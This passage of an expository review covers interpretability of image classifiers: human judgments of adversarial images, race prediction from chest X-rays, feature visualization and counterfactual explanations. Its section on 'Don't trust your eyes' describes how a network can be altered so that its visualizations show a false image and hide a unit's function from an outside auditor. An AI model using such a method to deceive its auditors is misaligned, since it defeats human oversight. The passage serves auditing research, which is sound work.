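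### What people can see in adversarial images

People can recognize some of the patterns that networks respond to. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018) reports eight experiments in which people guessed how a network had labelled a strange image. In the first, 200 people looked at 48 abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had designed to fool AlexNet, an early image classifier. When they had to choose between the network's label and a random one, they chose the network's 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

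That last figure is the share of participants who agreed with the network. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that someone who matched the network on just two of the 48 images counted as agreeing with it. They calculate that blindfolded participants would have scored about 45% on the same measure. They reanalysed the data and instead reported the average share of images on which people and the network agreed.

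| What people chose between | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| The network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Eight images resembling television static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Nine possible misreadings of an altered digit | 16.0% | 11.1% |

Average agreement is above chance throughout, but a few easy images account for much of it. For example, one pattern labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. Agreement is at or below chance on 21 of the 48 images.

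Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternative labels harder to rule out. AlexNet had labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". People choosing between "volcano" and three random labels can pick the network's label from the colour alone, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead. Over ten images, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with the closer ones. Guessing would give 25%. AlexNet had chosen each label from a thousand options with over 99% confidence. Another experiment used images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, and with close alternatives people agreed with the networks slightly less often than chance. A pattern can therefore transfer between many networks without being meaningful to people.

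Most of these images contain patterns that anyone can see, so they reveal little about faint perturbations. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find the gibbon in the altered panda. They suggest that the reason may be the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in concepts, since the change is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, came closer to the original phenomenon by perturbing ordinary photographs. They optimized each perturbation against ten networks at once, each with an added layer that imitates the blurring of the human eye. Then 38 people saw the photographs for about 63 milliseconds each and pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

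A perturbation might cause errors just by degrading the image, so the researchers also showed photographs with the same perturbation turned upside down. The inverted perturbation hardly affects networks. Each person was tested on up to three pairs of classes, giving 91 comparisons, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance.

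However, the changes reached 32 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values. People can notice changes that large, and with unlimited time they generally named the original object. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data, with errors roughly 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the upside-down control. They concede that large perturbations may cause some of this increase by covering up telling parts of the object.

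Their own later experiments avoid both problems. In one, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. For a photograph of an omelette, one copy might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", by 2 to 16 steps. People chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks and more like a truck in others. They answered differently about the same pair depending on the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted copy. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, their choices followed the perturbation about 6 percentage points more often than chance.

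At 2 steps, people followed it on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations.

The 52% is statistically reliable, which makes it hard to maintain that these patterns exist only for machines. But people would score 52% if they noticed a relevant difference in four pairs out of every hundred and guessed on the rest. The experiment also forced people to answer, so it can pick up a leaning that nobody would report unprompted. Having a concept of a cat involves much more, such as recognizing new cats, telling them from foxes and explaining a mistake. No one in these experiments had to say what made one omelette more cat-like, and the answer may be ordinary. For instance, people tended to prefer perturbations with stronger edges, although that correlation was weak (0.16).

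These perturbations were also built to fool several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. There is no reason to expect people to respond the same way to a perturbation like Nakkiran's, which fools only one network.

### Information that experts cannot see

Some patterns in natural images carry a lot of information even though people cannot see them. Researchers trained and tested a classifier on ImageNet photographs after an extreme high-pass filter, which removes broad shapes and shading and leaves only the finest detail. The filtered photographs look plain grey, but the classifier identified about 50% of them correctly among 1,000 classes, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Rescaling the contrast makes the detail visible to people, so the experiment is not evidence that the patterns are beyond human understanding. The experiment shows that the information is available,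 but a classifier trained on ordinary photographs might not use it.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical scans, which radiologists generally consider close to impossible. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a network scores a randomly chosen member of a group higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The networks reached 0.91 to 0.99 on chest X-rays, even at hospitals that had supplied none of the training images.

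The obvious explanations did not account for this. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55 and diagnoses at most 0.61, while age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Clipping the brightest parts of the image to remove information about bone density left the AUC near 0.95. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases reached only 0.75, which leaves more room for doubt.

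Filtering did not isolate the pattern either. After a strong high-pass filter, the researchers and their radiologists could not recognize the images as X-rays, but networks trained on such images still predicted race well. Networks usually predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. Some information about race survived even when the researchers shrank the X-rays to 4 by 4 pixels, so fine detail cannot be the only source. The researchers could not identify any specific feature responsible for the predictions.

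A network that can predict race doesn't necessarily use that ability when it diagnoses disease. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) froze a network trained only to detect disease and trained a new output layer on its internal features. The new layer predicted race with an AUC of 0.86, so the disease network contained information about race, but the test can't show that the diagnoses depended on that information. The published paper concludes that medical models "appear to make use of this capability", although its experiments did not test this. Later work lends the claim some support. According to MIT News (2024), the models that predict demographics most accurately also have the largest gaps in performance between groups. Reliance on demographic information would produce this pattern, but a correlation across models doesn't establish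 that it did.

Researchers have since proposed explanations for the pattern. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race prediction was weaker in heart ultrasound videos and carried over poorly between hospitals, and attributed the predictions to other characteristics that differ between the groups. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares two large sets of X-rays and describes the differences in words. They attribute the racial signal to the way staff took the images, not to anatomy.

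Gichoya and colleagues found that prediction still worked when all the training images came from one type of equipment or one hospital site. Both results can be true because staff may position patients or set exposures differently on the same machine. But *RadDiff*'s explanation is still a hypothesis. The system's first description scored 47% on average on test cases with known answers, and a classifier may not use the difference that the system finds between two sets of images.

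### What has to be intelligible in an audit

One practical reason to require features to be intelligible is that someone has to state an audit finding, someone else has to check it, and a developer or regulator has to act on it. "Direction 4,117 raises the disease score" is of little use to any of them. A hospital can't tell from it whether the direction responds to a sign of disease, a trace of the scanner or a stand-in for race, each of which would call for different action. The hospital also can't judge whether the pattern will still hold if it buys a new scanner.

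The requirement also guards against false findings. Salvatore and colleagues found images for a string of random letters, and an auditor who never has to say what a pattern is could report those images as a discovery.

This is a strong argument for intelligible findings, but a finding can be intelligible even when the feature behind it is not. Nobody can yet point to the marks in an X-ray that reveal a patient's recorded race, but people can understand the claim "this network's internal features predict recorded race with an AUC of 0.86" and test it on new patients. They can also act on it by comparing a model's performance by race, sex and age, as Gichoya and colleagues recommend, without knowing what the pattern is. An auditor who insisted on describing the feature first would have reported nothing, and human supervision would not have made up for the omission. Banerjee and colleagues warn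 that a model could use race to misclassify every Black patient without radiologists being able to tell from the images.

The X-ray case is unusually favourable, because hospitals had recorded the patients' race and the researchers knew to look for it. Without such a label, an auditor can still describe a pattern by how to remove it and what happens when it is removed. For example, an auditor could report that accuracy falls by ten points when the finest detail is blurred, provided they have checked that blurring does no other damage. A developer would then know that the model depends on something and roughly where to look. The finding wouldn't show whether the dependence is legitimate, and the auditor shouldn't imply that it does.

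A pattern that nobody can name yet should still leave evidence that people can check. It might predict something in natural images that were not used to find it, as the X-ray pattern does across hospitals, or removing it from natural inputs might change the model's answers. Nakkiran's perturbations fail the first test. The pixel noise in his black and white squares also fails it, but would pass the second on the training images because his network had memorized the noise. An auditor would therefore be wrong to say that the network had learned nothing from it.

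A proposed explanation for a feature still needs testing. If differences in how staff take X-rays explain why a model can predict race from them, then equalizing positions and exposure settings should make race much harder to predict. If it doesn't, the explanation was wrong, but the pattern is no less real.

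## What feature visualizations show

An analyst can learn what a unit in a network responds to by searching a data set for images that activate it strongly, or by using feature visualization to generate an image that activates it even more. Feature visualization follows the same kind of gradient as an adversarial attack, but it usually starts from random noise, so there is no original image to stay close to.

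### Climbing from noise

Let f(x) be the activation of the chosen unit on an image x. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the basic update as

x ← x + η · ∂f/∂x

where η is the step size. The analyst computes how the activation changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This finds a local maximum, so different starting noise can lead to different images.

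The analyst also has to decide what f measures, such as one neuron at one position, a channel (the same detector averaged over all positions in the image), or the score for a class. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, got better images by maximizing a class's raw score than by maximizing its probability. The usual explanation is that lowering the other classes' scores also raises the probability, and this is often easier than adding evidence for the chosen class.

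Without further constraints, gradient ascent on an ordinary network produces an image close to static, full of fine patterns that strongly activate the unit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert do not fully understand why, but they trace part of it to layers that skip or merge neighbouring positions, which create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels.

The mathematics of Ilyas and colleagues suggests another cause. In the earlier example with two equally informative coordinates, the best classifier gave them weights of 2 and 40. Those weights are also the gradient, so ascent moves the input twenty times as far along the second coordinate as along the first. But the class means are 4 apart on the first coordinate and 0.2 apart on the second. The direction of ascent is therefore about 84 degrees from the line between the class means, so ascent towards a class barely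 makes the input look more like it. Adversarial training in the same example reduces the angle to about 24 degrees. Ilyas and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this result, which helps explain why the gradients of robust networks tend to look more meaningful to people.

### Making the image readable

Analysts use several kinds of constraint to get a readable image. One kind targets high frequencies (rapid changes from pixel to pixel). Analysts can penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, but both methods also discourage real edges. A gentler method is to represent the image as a sum of waves and rescale them so that ascent doesn't favour the fine ones. This changes which local maximum the search is likely to reach, but still allows fine patterns to form.

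*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stricter version called MACO. According to *Back to the Baseline* (2025), MACO fixes the strength of each frequency at its average over a data set and optimizes only the phase, which determines where each wave's peaks fall.

Another constraint requires the image to keep activating its target after small random transformations. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. Crawford and colleagues found that similar changes undo most attacks designed to exploit one network's bugs but few ordinary PGD attacks. Random transformations therefore probably filter out many quirks of a single network but leave fragile, predictive features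 in place.

The strongest constraint is a learned image prior. The analyst trains a second network to generate realistic images and searches only among the images that network can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but *Feature Visualization* notes that it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior.

### What the constraints may hide

Ilyas and colleagues argue that if a network relies on patterns people can't read, any picture people can read must leave out something the network uses. They conclude that no explanation of such a network can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network, and that getting both requires changing how the network learns.

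They did not test this on visualizations, but the high-pass experiment described earlier gives good reason to take it seriously. In that experiment, a classifier recognized about half of ImageNet's test photographs from their finest detail alone, which is the detail a frequency penalty suppresses. Blurring would similarly erase the compression grid in the heron photographs, so the visualization would show grey plumage whether or not the classifier depended on the grid.

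Without constraints, a feature visualization mixes any non-robust features with checkerboard patterns from the gradient and bugs specific to one network, and an auditor can't tell them apart from the image alone. Comparing visualizations made with weak and strong constraints can still help. A pattern that disappears under stronger constraints is worth testing on natural images before dismissing it.

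### Whether gradients point to what matters

Feature visualization assumes that the gradient leads towards something the network relies on. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) uses a test called DiffROAR to check a related assumption on real images, that the pixels with the largest gradients matter most for the network's prediction.

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient for the predicted class.
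2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top k% of pixels in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the accuracy for the bottom pixels from the accuracy for the top ones.

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a useful one scores above zero. For ordinary ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative than those with the largest. The result varied with the data. The gradients of simple fully connected networks did well on photographs of house numbers but were mostly no better than random on pictures of clothes. Adversarially trained networks scored above zero much more consistently,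 and training against larger perturbations raised their scores further.

DiffROAR trains new networks, so it measures how much information the selected pixels carry, and the original network may not have used that information. A new network might also learn from the shape of the mask. Shah and colleagues therefore built a data set in which they knew which pixels a network would have to use. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains the same meaningless square in every image. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

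Ordinary networks reached 99.99% accuracy and almost never changed their answer when the researchers blanked out the square. Yet their gradients highlighted the square as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the extra highlighting feature leakage, because the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. They prove it occurs in a simplified version of the task with a very wide network.

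This is a clear case of a network being sensitive to a feature without relying on it. Changing what appears in the square's position could alter the answer, since a digit sometimes appears there, but the square contributes almost nothing to the answer for the actual image. Visualizations of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, argues that a model's behaviour does not determine its gradients. For example, f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 0.001 sin(10,000x) never differ by more than 0.001, and they agree exactly at infinitely many points. But the slope of f is always 1, while the slope of g ranges from −9 to 11. Training based only on outputs does little to favour f over g.

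The same is true of internal features. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, a and b. We could replace them with a + b and a − b, and adjust the next layer to recover a and b. The network's outputs would stay the same, but visualizing its units would produce different images. Srinivas accepts that some common designs may favour particular directions, but he considers it risky to rely on structure that nobody trained for. He proposes training networks to be smooth, which makes gradients less arbitrary, and hopes similar constraints can do the same for features.

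His argument shows that an auditor can't infer how a network behaves on natural inputs from its gradients alone. Studying one network can still be worthwhile, because its units and gradients are definite. A reader commented under his post that the models in such examples agree "nearly everywhere of interest" and differ mainly on inputs that nobody cares about. Feature visualization searches among those inputs.

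### Networks built to show false images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this gap to make a unit respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization shows a doughnut. They took an existing feather unit F and doughnut unit D, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images at any stage of feature visualization. In simplified form, the new unit A computes

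B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large constant. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The gradient then flows only through the doughnut unit.

The trick works because the classifier can tell the two kinds of image apart with 99.49% accuracy. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the visualizations of every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet), the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the units' visualizations show the Mona Lisa.

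Another version works without a classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs, so the researchers added components that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs produce but dominate at higher levels. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly identical visualizations, with no change in accuracy. Gradient Slingshots, a different group's method, also makes visualizations show a chosen image while largely preserving the model's performance.

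These deceptions require someone to alter the network, so they do not show that visualizations of ordinary networks are misleading in the same way. They matter most when an outside auditor examines a model that a company trained, because the company could hide a unit's function from an auditor who relies on visualizations, and the usual accuracy tests would not reveal the deception.

### Visualizations in ordinary networks

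Geirhos and colleagues also devised a check for unaltered networks. If a visualization of "cat" shows which features the network uses to classify cats, then in the layers before the output it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They compared activations layer by layer in Inception-V1, on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two of different classes score 0.

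The visualizations' similarity scores stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat produced a response no more similar to the response to real cats than a pizza or an aeroplane did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

That is a strong conclusion to draw from one visualization method and the class units of one network. Some differences are also harmless, because a synthetic image can have odd colours and no background and still contain the right parts. But the mismatch also appears in layers that supposedly detect parts of objects, where such differences should matter less. At a minimum, the result shows that a visualization can reach a high class score through unusual processing inside the network.

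Their theoretical result concerns what anyone could infer from even a perfect visualization. An auditor who knows which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, may still be unable to predict its activation for a new input. For example, suppose one unit computes 0.9a + 0.1b and another computes 0.1a + 0.9b, where a and b range from 0 to 1. Both units reach their maximum of 1 when a and b are 1, and their minimum of 0 when a and b are 0, so their visualizations are identical. But when a = 1 and b = 0, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

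Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's activation from its two extremes can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint. Knowing that the function is convex or always increases with its inputs does not help. Prediction becomes reliable only under very strong assumptions, such as a straight-line function of a single input. These results concern the worst case, so a visualization might still be informative about most units in practice, but experiments would have to test this.

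### What people can predict from them

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people could predict a channel's response in Inception-V1. Ten participants familiar with neural networks saw nine images that strongly activate the channel and nine that minimally activate it, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly. The example images were either synthetic, made by the method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, or photographs from ImageNet. In a control condition, participants saw no examples.

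Defenders of visualization could reply that the photographs had an unfair advantage because the test also used photographs. Synthetic images are supposed to be useful mainly because they separate what activates a unit from what merely occurs alongside it. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, for example, so photographs alone may not show which of the two a unit detects.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this advantage directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covered. In one copy they covered the square that reduced the activation most, and in the other the square that reduced it least. People recruited online had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. In both experiments, guessing would be correct 50% of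 the time.

| Examples people saw | Chose the activating photograph | Chose the less damaging cover |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

Synthetic images help people, but no more than photographs do in the experiment designed to favour synthetic images, and less than photographs do in the other experiment. In the covering task, people scored 60% without any examples, perhaps by assuming that units respond to the main object. People who saw synthetic images and photographs together also scored 67%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored 69% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs.

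The choice of units and the participants' lack of expertise explain little of the poor results. In the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues, units that seemed especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones, and a follow-up found no significant difference between experts and lay people. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability*, a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems by the group that ran both experiments, individual units in newer and larger image models are no easier to interpret, and may be harder.

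Borowski and colleagues report in an appendix that their synthetic images activated units about ten times as strongly as the most strongly activating photographs did. When they stopped the optimization at an activation that photographs can reach, the images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. The readable part of a visualization therefore seems to form at activations the unit never reaches in ordinary use.

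Both experiments used one visualization method, one older network and only extreme activations. They leave open whether better methods would do better.

### Newer methods and the same dilemma

*Feature Accentuation* changes where the search begins. Instead of noise, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a photograph and exaggerates whatever activates the chosen unit. The objective is

activation of the unit − λ × distance from the photograph

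The distance is between the two images' activations in one layer of the network, usually an early one. With a large λ the photograph hardly changes, and with λ at zero the result becomes more like an ordinary feature visualization. The method is related to altering an image until a classifier changes its decision, but it can target any unit.

Accentuated images pass the layer-by-layer check that ordinary visualizations fail. On average, their activations correlate more closely with those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations correlate with one another. They pass partly because the objective rewards activations close to those of a real photograph. A human test used photographs that activate a unit strongly but differ from its usual top examples. People predicted the unit's response to similar photographs with 58.4% accuracy from accentuated images, 55.9% from the unit's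 top examples and 50.3% with no explanation. The paper reports a significant benefit, but the 2.5-point gap between accentuated images and top examples is only half the standard error printed for either figure.

The method can also produce false evidence. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of the animal came to look like a bus, although the iguana strongly inhibits the network's school-bus score. They therefore recommend showing changes only where a separate method finds that the original photograph already activates the unit.

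*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real images instead of maximizing a unit's activation. It adjusts a synthetic image until its activations in earlier layers are distributed like those of real images relevant to the unit. For units inside the network, it weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so that grass doesn't appear in the visualization of a beak just because birds often stand on grass. On newer networks, including vision transformers, the images look much cleaner than MACO's, which tend to repeat the same pattern.

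However, the real images now determine much of what the visualization shows. A visualization of "heron" made from the statistics of heron photographs will probably look like a heron even if the classifier depends mostly on something else. Görgün and colleagues criticize learned image generators for mixing information from the model with information from another source, but their own method has a milder form of the same problem.

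Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to balance the two aims explicitly. They argue that existing visualizations tend to be either unreadable or unfaithful, and they replace the single best image with samples from a distribution:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of the image among natural images, s(x) is the activation of the feature, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at 0, the samples are natural images. With β at 2, each additional unit of activation multiplies an image's probability, relative to p(x), by about 7.4. Of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to that of natural images in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

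The formula also improves on collecting every image whose activation exceeds a threshold, because a small change in the threshold can replace many of the examples. In a two-dimensional test with an average activation of 7, the new distribution was closer to the original (a distance of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1) than the thresholded distribution was (0.62). Zhou and colleagues then applied the method to DINOv3, a recent vision model.

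In practice, p comes from a diffusion model, so the samples can contain only what that model can generate. In experiments by Li and colleagues, diffusion training learned very little from the non-robust features of supervised networks. The samples may therefore leave out a faint pattern that the audited classifier uses.

Text is also harder to work with because it consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words). An image is still an image after a small change to every pixel, but a small change to a word's internal representation usually produces something that matches no word. An analyst who applies ascent to a language model eventually has to convert the result back to real words, which may lose the activation the search achieved. However, Zhou and colleagues point out that tokens give analysts fixed units to which they can attach a meaning, which images lack.

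### From a picture to a claim about the model

A successful ascent supports the claim that a pattern can activate a unit, but only for the whole synthetic image, because the part an analyst recognizes may not be the part that causes the activation. It doesn't establish that the pattern activates the unit in natural inputs, where the unit may respond to something else, or to the same pattern among many others. A high activation also doesn't show that the network has a matching concept, as Salvatore and colleagues found when they produced strongly matching images for a string of random letters.

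The people who developed feature visualization mostly agree that it is not enough on its own. *Feature Visualization* says that the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding" by itself and recommends combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues advise using it to explore a network, but not to confirm findings about it.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give an example of this use. One unit's visualization showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. They then made the search produce several images that differed from one another. Some had no eyes or had upward curves, so fur seemed a better explanation. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with fur, but they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled fur.

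## What counterfactual images made by gradient ascent show

Feature visualization can suggest what a unit detects in general, but it doesn't explain why a network gave a particular photograph its label. A counterfactual explanation explains a single decision by describing a similar input that would have led to a different one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have granted the loan at £45,000. She learns what to change or contest without having to understand the model.

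### One search with two names

To find a counterfactual for an input x, Wachter and colleagues keep the model f fixed and look for a new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output they want and d is a measure of distance. The squared term is large when the model's output is far from y′, and d is large when x′ is far from x. In practice they solve for x′, raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′.

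PGD uses gradient ascent to push the model towards a chosen answer while limiting how far the input can change. The counterfactual search requires the model to reach the chosen answer and keeps the change to the input small, as many other adversarial attacks do. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this similarity, calling an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name".

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, work out when the two searches give identical results. Suppose the model's score is w·x + b, which approximates many models over short distances, and the score has to change by m. With squared L2 distance, and with λ used as in the formula above, the best change is

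δ = m w / (‖w‖² + 1/λ)

As λ grows, this approaches m w / ‖w‖², the shortest change that reaches the target. The DeepFool attack takes exactly this step when the target is the boundary between two answers. Restricting the search to realistic inputs doesn't distinguish counterfactual methods from attacks either. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare a counterfactual method and an attack that both search through a generative model, and show that the two have the same objective if they use the same generator and may change every feature.

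The search works well on data with a few meaningful columns. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, then searched for changes to these inputs that would bring each predicted grade to the average. For Black students, the counterfactual changed their race to white, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that left race unchanged would not be evidence that race had no effect, because each counterfactual describes only some of what a prediction depends on.

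The distance function determined much of the rest of the counterfactual. For a Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28, plain squared distance produced a white student with an implausible grade average of 5.3 and an exam score of 28.9. Scaling each column by its spread changed the counterfactual's grade average to 3.4 and its exam score to 33.4.

### Why one explains and the other doesn't

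If searching for a counterfactual explanation is formally equivalent to searching for an adversarial example, it is puzzling that the first produces helpful advice about loans and the second produces coloured noise. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) calls this an apparent paradox. Wachter and colleagues had offered two reasons for the difference. Attacks usually make small changes to many variables, whereas an explanation should change only a few. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

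Browne and Swift reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify an image. That change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Printed and photographed adversarial images also still fool networks, so such images are clearly possible. Browne and Swift think the difference is whether the variables mean something to people, as a loan applicant's income does and the redness of one pixel does not. They suggest stating counterfactuals in terms of a network's internal units instead, for example, that the label "building" would have become "car" if a unit that responds to hubcaps had been more active. That requires units with clear meanings, which superposition makes hard to find.

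Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that an attack can also change meaningful variables. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. Freiesleben instead proposes two formal differences between counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples.

- An adversarial example must be misclassified. A perfect classifier would have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn as a similar-looking 9, but no adversarial examples.
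- A counterfactual must be the nearest input with a different answer, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose.

The second condition protects against false causes. Suppose a higher salary alone would get a woman her loan, but the bank shows her a slightly more distant alternative in which she earns more and is also a man. If the model ignores gender, this explanation is wrong, even though the model would approve the man.

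For an auditor, how close the altered image is to the original matters more than whether the model misclassifies it, because people judge a label by what they see in the image, while the auditor wants to know what the model responds to. The altered panda image that the model labeled "gibbon" is misclassified, but a version with the smallest change that produces that label would also be a correct counterfactual.

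### An accurate counterfactual that looks unchanged

Each example in the data that Tsipras and colleagues constructed has one strong input and 10,000 faint ones. A classifier that averages the faint inputs and ignores the strong one gets an average of 0.03 for a typical positive example, and its answer changes when the average falls below zero. Each faint input has a weight of 1/10,000, so ‖w‖² is also 1/10,000, and the formula above gives a change of −0.03 for every faint input and zero for the strong one. Lowering each faint input by just over 0.03 reverses the answer.

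Each faint input varies with a standard deviation of 1, so the altered example looks the same as the original. The counterfactual still describes this classifier exactly, because the classifier gives equal weight to all the faint inputs and none to the strong one.

If an auditor rejects this result as noise and asks for a change that people can see, one option is to alter fewer inputs by larger amounts. The faint inputs have to fall by 300 in total, so the L1 distance (the sum of the sizes of the changes) is 300 however the fall is divided. Lowering 100 inputs by 3 each therefore gives the same distance as lowering all the faint inputs by 0.03. The larger changes are visible and work equally well, but they wrongly suggest that those 100 inputs are special.

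The auditor could instead use a generator trained on the same data to produce a realistic example. The generator will have learned that the strong input matches the label 95% of the time, so it will probably reverse the strong input as well. The image then changes visibly along with the classifier's prediction, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the classifier uses the strong input. The auditor could discover the mistake by restoring only the strong input and seeing that the prediction does not change back.

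The nearest counterfactual is accurate here because the classifier uses only the faint inputs. It can mislead when a model is sensitive to something that hardly varies in natural data. The heron classifier from earlier computes 2p + 50q, where p is the greyness of the plumage and q is a faint pattern that never exceeds 0.001 in real photographs. For a bird with a score of 1, the nearest counterfactual in L2 distance lowers q by about 0.02, twenty times its natural maximum, and barely changes p.

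Wachter and colleagues suggest avoiding this error with a distance that divides each variable's change by that variable's typical deviation from its median, then adds up the results. If p and q are spread evenly over their ranges, the distance to the boundary is forty times as great when changing q as when changing p, so the counterfactual changes the plumage. The scaling steers the search toward what the classifier relies on, whether or not the change is visible. Scaling each pixel separately would not do the same for photographs, because a faint pattern combines many pixels, each of which varies a lot on its own.

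### Readable changes from robust models

Researchers have mostly tried to make the changes readable instead. One way is to explain an adversarially trained model. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) searched within a fixed L2 distance of the original image for the version that the model most confidently placed in a chosen class. An ordinary network became highly confident almost immediately, but the only visible change was high-frequency noise. With robust networks trained on CIFAR-10, cats gained pointed ears, cars gained wheels and deer gained antlers. These features were already visible at a distance of 1.0, twice the size of the perturbations in the relabelling experiments.

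The RATIO training method adds a second kind of adversarial training on unrelated images, where the network has to remain unsure even under attack. This discourages high confidence unless recognizable features of a class are present. On CIFAR-10, RATIO reached 93.5% accuracy, compared with 96.2% for ordinary training and 90.8% for a standard form of adversarial training. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, from 81.5% with ordinary training to 74.4% with RATIO.

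In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to ImageNet and found that the distance function again affected the result. The L2 norm spread changes into the background, while the L1 norm concentrated them in a few pixels with unnatural colours. They chose a compromise, the L1.5 norm, which raises each pixel's change to the power 1.5 before adding. Eighteen machine-learning researchers judged 38.2% of the L1.5 images realistic, compared with 33.8% for L2 and 23.5% for L1. L1.5 and L2 were about equal at introducing meaningful features of the new class (63.1% and 64.0%).

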